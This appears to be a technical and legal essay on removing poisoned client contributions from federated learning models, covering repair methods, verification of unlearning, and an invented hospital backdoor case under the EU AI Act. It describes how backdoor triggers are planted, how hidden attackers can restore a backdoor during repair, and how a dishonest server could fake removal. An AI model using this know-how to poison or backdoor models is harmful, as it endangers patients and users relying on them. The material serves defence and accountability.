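*FedUP* needs only the client models from the last round. The server averages the malicious models and the honest ones separately, finds the large parameters on which the two averages differ most, and sets them to zero. In tests with backdoored photographs, the server zeroed 3% to 12% of the parameters in the treated layers. The model gave the attackers' chosen answers for 73% to 93% of the malicious data before the repair and 2% to 5% afterwards. Recovery took one to three rounds, compared with 23 to 56 for retraining.

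Both methods depend on the malicious clients' most recent behaviour. The FedUP tests started the repair in a round when the attack was under way, and FAUN assumes that attackers keep pushing in the same direction. If an attacker had behaved honestly for the last ten rounds, both methods would have little evidence of the attack to use. Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, argue that contributions during critical periods of training can have lasting effects. Their method keeps a compact summary of each client's updates throughout training and uses these summaries to choose a few honest clients for a short retraining.

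### If the wrong clients were named

The accuracy of the list of suspected clients limits how well a repair can work. Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover with lists that missed up to half of the malicious clients or wrongly included up to half of the honest ones. After an availability attack, the recovered model was about as accurate as one retrained with the same list, except when FedAvg was in use and the list missed at least 40% of the attackers. In a separate test with the Trim rule, missed attackers tried to restore a backdoor by amplifying their updates, but the backdoor's success rate stayed low.

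Wang and colleagues found a more effective attack. In their main test, the server expels 20 malicious clients out of 100, but 16 of the remaining 80 are also malicious. These 16 behave honestly during the original training, so methods that look for past poisoning cannot detect them. When the server asks for exact updates during the repair, they send updates that pull the model back towards the poisoned version. After FedRecover finished, the backdoor worked 98% of the time with FedAvg, but only 2% to 3% of the time with the Median and Trim rules. After an availability attack, however, the error rate was still 39% with Median and 23% with Trim.

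Wang and colleagues' remedy, UnlearnGuard, compares each estimate with the client's recent stored updates. After the first few rounds, the server requests an exact update only if the estimate doesn't fit that history, so undetected attackers have fewer chances to send malicious updates. UnlearnGuard reduced the backdoor's success rate to 1% or less. It should help less against an undetected attacker that poisoned the original training, because that client's stored updates are harmful too.

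*FedUP* measured the harm from a false accusation by removing one honest client from groups of 10 and 20. Overall accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, and accuracy on the removed client's own data fell by 5 to 15 points. Accuracy on that client's data stayed above the model's accuracy on new data, probably because other clients had similar examples. *FedUP* concludes that the damage is limited and recoverable.

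That conclusion may not hold for a client with rare data. Suppose a children's hospital has the only scans of a disease that accounts for 50 of 10,000 test images. Removing the hospital could make the model miss every case of the disease, yet overall accuracy would fall by no more than half a percentage point. Detectors also tend to flag honest clients with unusual data. A group should therefore test the repaired model separately on the kinds of data the expelled client held.

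It should also be possible to undo a removal. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) includes reversibility among the goals of a removal system. Reversibility requires keeping earlier versions and other records. If a server using FedRecover removed an innocent client but still had its updates, it could repeat the repair with that client included.

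### Checking that the contribution is gone

The most direct test is to run the repaired model on inputs that contain the known trigger. If the attack's success rate is low, this trigger no longer works, but the attacker may have planted another one. The rate should also be compared with that of a model that has no backdoor. Jiang and colleagues report a success rate of about 10% after recovery, but their test had ten classes and about a tenth of the images already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so an accurate model with no backdoor would score about the same.

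A second test, membership inference, measures how often one can correctly guess from the model's answers whether particular records were in its training data. A success rate of 50% is no better than chance. After an availability attack, Zhao and colleagues measured 48% for retraining, 52% for FAUN, 58% for FedRecover and 69% for FedEraser. A result near 50% shows only that this test detected no trace of the records.

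Even a model with exactly the expected parameters wouldn't prove that the server had removed anything. Different batches of examples can have the same average gradient, just as different client updates can have the same average. A dishonest server could therefore keep its model and claim that it had trained on other examples all along. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that such substitutions are possible for standard models and datasets. They concluded that a server can prove removal only by letting an auditor check the procedure.

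Researchers disagree about how easy this forgery is. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that a randomly chosen example is extremely unlikely to work as a substitute unless someone has engineered the data for that purpose. However, a dishonest server might do that. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also devised two procedures that pass existing checks while the model retains the information, described in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024).

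Nguyen and colleagues therefore distinguish completeness (no influence remains) from correctness (the server followed the agreed procedure). Tests of the model provide evidence of completeness, but a server can pass them or invent the results without running the procedure. Cryptographic proofs can establish correctness, though they require a lot of computation for large models. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs and adds defences against two known ways of choosing substitute examples. Signed records of each step, like ExclaveFL's, could also show that the repair used no update from an expelled client.

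Proof that the server ran every step of FedRecover correctly doesn't guarantee a clean model, though. In Wang and colleagues' test, the server followed the method exactly, and the resulting model's backdoor still worked 98% of the time.

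## Who must keep records and answer for an attack: the EU AI Act

After an attack, a group may have to answer to regulators, injured patients and the client it accuses. In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 determines which records must already exist and who must report the fault. An invented incident shows how its rules would apply.

Ten hospitals form an association to train a model that finds tumours in chest scans. The association runs the server, and in September 2028 it puts the model into service at all ten hospitals under its own name. Hospital 7 sent poisoned updates during training, so the model classifies any scan with a small white square in the corner as healthy. On 3 May 2029, a doctor at hospital 3 discovers that the model missed an obvious tumour in January, and the patient's treatment begins four months late.

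### When the duties begin

The example is set in 2029 because most of the relevant duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices. The example assumes that the tumour model is a medical device that needs an assessment by an outside body, which makes it high-risk under Annex I.

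| Duty | Article | Did the Omnibus change the wording? | Start date for medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | 10 | Slightly | 2 August 2028 |
| Automatic logs | 12 and 19 | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Resistance to poisoning | 15 | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Agreements with suppliers | 25 | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| Duties of hospitals that use the model | 26 | No | 2 August 2028 |
| Reports of serious incidents | 73 | No | 2 August 2026 |

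The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the rules that define them. A manufacturer could therefore argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73 until August 2028.

Whether the high-risk rules apply also depends on the launch date. If the association had launched the model in July 2028, they would apply only after a significant change to its design. It is unclear whether more rounds of federated training would count as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

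The duties could also become lighter. The Omnibus requires the European Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product laws provide equivalent protection. The Commission can then limit many of the Act's requirements for products covered by those laws, including those in Articles 10, 12, 15, 19 and 25.

### Who counts as the provider

Most of the duties fall on the provider. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. The association fits this definition. The hospitals are deployers, meaning they use the system under their own authority.

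Other arrangements would lead to different answers:

- If a software company ran the server and sold the model under its own brand, the company would be the provider.
- If each hospital put the model into service under its own name, there would probably be ten providers, including hospital 7.
- If the hospitals used a shared project name without founding an association, the answer would be uncertain. The definition includes any "other body", but it has no rule for joint providers, and a loose project may have no legal existence that a regulator could hold responsible.

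*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes real AI value chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. Federated learning is an example, since one hospital can help train a model, supply part of it and use the result.

The provider can also change after launch, because Article 25 makes a hospital that substantially modifies the model the provider of the modified system. This could happen if hospital 3 trained its copy further on local scans. The association would then have to give hospital 3 documentation, technical access and information about known faults. However, the Act doesn't treat a change as substantial if the provider planned for it in the original assessment and the intended purpose stays the same. The association can therefore reduce uncertainty about who the provider is by describing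 future training in that assessment.

### The hospitals' agreement

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, access and help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added models to the list and made breaches of this rule punishable by fines.

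The list doesn't mention data or updates, but an update could count as a component, and training could count as a service. Recital 88, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, supports this reading because it lists model training and retraining among the purposes of suppliers' contributions. So a hospital that only sends updates probably needs an agreement, though the text doesn't settle this.

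The article leaves the details to the parties. The AI Office, the Commission department that helps to enforce the Act, may publish voluntary model terms. For an investigation into poisoning, the most useful terms would require each hospital to:

- sign its updates and report a stolen key immediately
- keep the exact dataset it trained on for an agreed period
- let an independent inspector examine that dataset after an incident
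- accept a fixed procedure for accusations, suspension and expulsion.

Without such terms, hospital 7 could lawfully delete an old training set before anyone suspected it, unless another law required it to keep the scans.

### Data quality and poisoning

Article 10 requires training data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The association is responsible for meeting this requirement but can't see the scans. Burgler (2025) concludes that federated learning complicates data governance, robustness and bias reduction. The association can ask each hospital to check its own data, and records like ExclaveFL's could prove that every hospital ran the agreed check. Deliberately mislabelled scans may still pass it.

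Article 15 requires systems to be resilient against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter them by exploiting their vulnerabilities. One could argue that this rule doesn't cover Hospital 7, because it was an authorised participant. One could also argue that the hospital acted without authorisation, because the association had allowed it only to train the model and sabotage went beyond that.

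A later part of the same article is easier to apply because it isn't limited to attacks by outsiders. It requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve data poisoning and model poisoning. If hospital 7 mislabelled its scans, that was data poisoning. The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than is usual in federated learning, as manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. An update with deliberately altered numbers doesn't clearly fit that definition, although the article also mentions attacks that exploit "model flaws".

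A regulator would assess whether the association's measures were appropriate, and the association doesn't have to guarantee that they stop every attack. Defences often fail when clients' data differ, so an association that relied on a single filter and kept nothing for a later investigation would find it harder to show that its measures were appropriate than one that had prepared for the filter to fail.

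### Logs of use and records of training

The Act requires automatic logs only for the finished system. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events over its lifetime that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its release and check how it operates. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu), and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. None of these articles mentions training rounds or client updates.

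Under Article 2(8) in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), the Act generally doesn't apply to development before a system goes on the market or into service. This weakens the argument that a system's lifetime includes its training. The argument is stronger for a model that keeps training after its launch, because a later round could substantially modify a system already in use, and Article 12 requires logs that help to identify such modifications.

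The technical documentation, which providers must keep for ten years, covers training before launch. Annex IV requires it to describe how each version relates to previous ones, and Hogan Lovells' *Technical documentation obligations for AI providers* explains that providers must also detail the development process and its methods. The documentation might show that ten hospitals trained the model with FedAvg for 200 rounds, but a description of the method can't show which hospital planted a backdoor.

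| Record | Does the Act require it? | Minimum period | Use after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the model in use | Yes | Six months | Finding other scans that the model misread |
| Description of the training | Yes | Ten years | Understanding how the server combined updates |
| Each hospital's signed updates | Not expressly | None | Tracing the backdoor to a hospital |

Even the logs of use may be incomplete. By 3 May 2029, a hospital that keeps logs for exactly six months has deleted those from September and October 2028, the first two months of use. But six months is only a minimum, and the retention period must suit the system's purpose. A cancer model probably needs a longer period, since a missed tumour can take much longer than six months to be discovered.

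### Reporting the missed tumour

Hospital 3 must act first, because Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for the product). The hospital must also stop using the model if it has reason to think that normal use could endanger patients. The other nine hospitals have the same model, so the association should warn them the same day.

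According to DLA Piper (2025), a serious incident is a malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of several harms, including death, serious harm to health and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reports of these incidents as an early-warning system and a way to make providers accountable. The draft lists misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

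Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or was reasonably likely to have done so. It also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident:

| Type of incident | Deadline | Last day if someone noticed it on 3 May |
|---|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days | 18 May |
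| Death | 10 days | 13 May |
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 5 May |

An incomplete first report is enough to meet the deadline, so the association doesn't have to trace the backdoor within 15 days.

For medical devices, however, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The association would report the missed tumour under the EU's Medical Device Regulation instead. That law also has a general limit of 15 days, but it allows only 10 after a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health. The shorter limit could apply to the delayed treatment. The association might also have to report under the AI Act if the fault mainly affected one ethnic group and so breached anti-discrimination law.

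### Investigating before repairing

After an Article 73 report, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Medical Device Regulation has a similar ban.

Every repair method changes the evidence. The parameters that FedUP sets to zero, for example, may be the ones an expert needs to examine. The association should therefore stop the model, save an exact copy with its hash, and preserve the misread scan, the logs and any stored updates. It can then test repairs on a separate copy.

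The Omnibus gave the AI Office the power to order companies to retain all data and documents needed for an investigation. But the AI Office mainly supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems in very large online platforms. The tumour model belongs to neither group, so the association can't count on such an order and should include a duty to preserve evidence in its agreement.

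A repaired model may also need a new assessment before the hospitals can use it, if the repair counts as a substantial modification. Retraining the model without hospital 7 could qualify, especially if hospital 7 was the only source of a certain kind of scan and the model now performs worse on those scans.

### Keeping updates under data-protection law

The association needs the individual updates to trace the backdoor with FLForensics, and those updates may reveal information about patients. The EDPS's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the resulting models are anonymous, and calls for careful technical and legal analysis. The ICO, the UK regulator, explains in *Federated learning* that attackers may be able to extract features of the training data from local models and updates.

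If an update contains personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to storing it. The association needs a specific purpose and a legal basis, and it must limit how much data it stores and for how long. To store health data, it also needs one of the special justifications that the GDPR lists.

The AI Act's rules on poisoning don't override these requirements. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which lets providers process sensitive data under strict conditions to detect and correct bias, but searching for an attacker is a different purpose. The association would have to explain under the GDPR why it needs the updates to keep the model safe and why less data wouldn't be enough.

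Test results can help answer that. In one experiment, FLForensics did as well with 50 stored rounds as with 150. If the association's own tests gave similar results, it would struggle to justify storing 150.

The storage period should reflect how long a fault can stay hidden. In the example, eight months passed between launch and discovery, so deleting the updates after six months would have made tracing impossible. Keeping them forever would be equally hard to defend. The association could encrypt the updates and keep them until a set time after it withdraws that version of the model. It could also split the key with an outside trustee, so that it can open them only together with the trustee.

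*Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024), from the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, presents the regulator's view. It lists the risk that someone could observe a single client's update among those to assess. If an assessment finds that updates could expose personal information, it advises combining federated learning with other privacy technologies. Secure aggregation is an obvious candidate, but the association would then have no individual updates to store.

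The AI Act requires appropriate measures against poisoning, and data-protection law requires appropriate protection of patients, but neither specifies how to balance the two. The association should therefore choose between secure aggregation and stored updates before training, and record its reasons in a data-protection impact assessment.

### Who pays

The AI Act provides for fines but doesn't determine who compensates the patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does so in part. It covers software and applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, and a third party's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

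The patient could therefore claim against the association, as the likely manufacturer, without knowing which hospital planted the backdoor. Hospital 3 might also be liable under national law if its doctors relied on the model carelessly.

Tracing matters when the association tries to recover the money from hospital 7. That claim would depend on the hospitals' agreement and national law. The agreement should state who bears the loss if an intruder sent the poisoned updates with a stolen key. Otherwise, the association could prove where the updates came from and still lose the claim because it couldn't prove that hospital 7 was at fault.

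### What an accusation would need

Suppose the association runs FLForensics on the misread scan and the result points to hospital 7. The association would first have to use the recorded hashes and signatures to show that the evidence is genuine. Because it runs the server, it also has a motive to blame a member for its own mistakes. The evidence is more convincing if the other hospitals have their own copies of the hashes and an independent expert takes custody of the files after the incident.

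The association should also state how often its method wrongly flags innocent clients as attackers. FLForensics wrongly flagged about 0.6% of honest clients in its main tests. If errors were independent, an investigation involving nine innocent hospitals would wrongly flag at least one of them about 5% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because the tests had 40 to 100 clients and the method looks for clusters, which are harder to recognise among ten clients. FLForensics also has no calculated limit on false accusations like the one ZK-Trace provides for leaked models.

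Hospital 7 then needs a real chance to reply. It might show that someone had stolen its key, or discover that one of its scanners stamps a white square on every image. If that scanner served a screening programme in which nearly everyone was healthy, the model could have learned to associate the square with being healthy from honest data. An inspector could check this by looking at the scans, but not from the influence scores alone.

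To test the accusation, hospital 7 needs the misread scan, the method's settings and its own stored updates. It can't simply receive the other hospitals' updates, because they may contain patient information. An independent expert could repeat the calculation with all the updates and give both sides the result.

The Omnibus contains a possible model for this procedure. Before the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules, it must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company see the case file, except for confidential material. These rights don't apply to a dispute between hospitals, but the association could write similar ones into its agreement.

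The agreement could also require stronger evidence for more serious consequences. A high score might justify leaving out hospital 7's updates for a few weeks while an inspector examines its data. Expulsion or a claim for damages should require further evidence, such as mislabelled scans in a dataset that matches the recorded hash.

The studies of FedTracker, FLForensics, FedAttr and the other tracing systems used simulated culprits, and none reports tracing a client in a deployed model. Hospitals and companies could settle a real dispute privately, so cases may exist without a public record.
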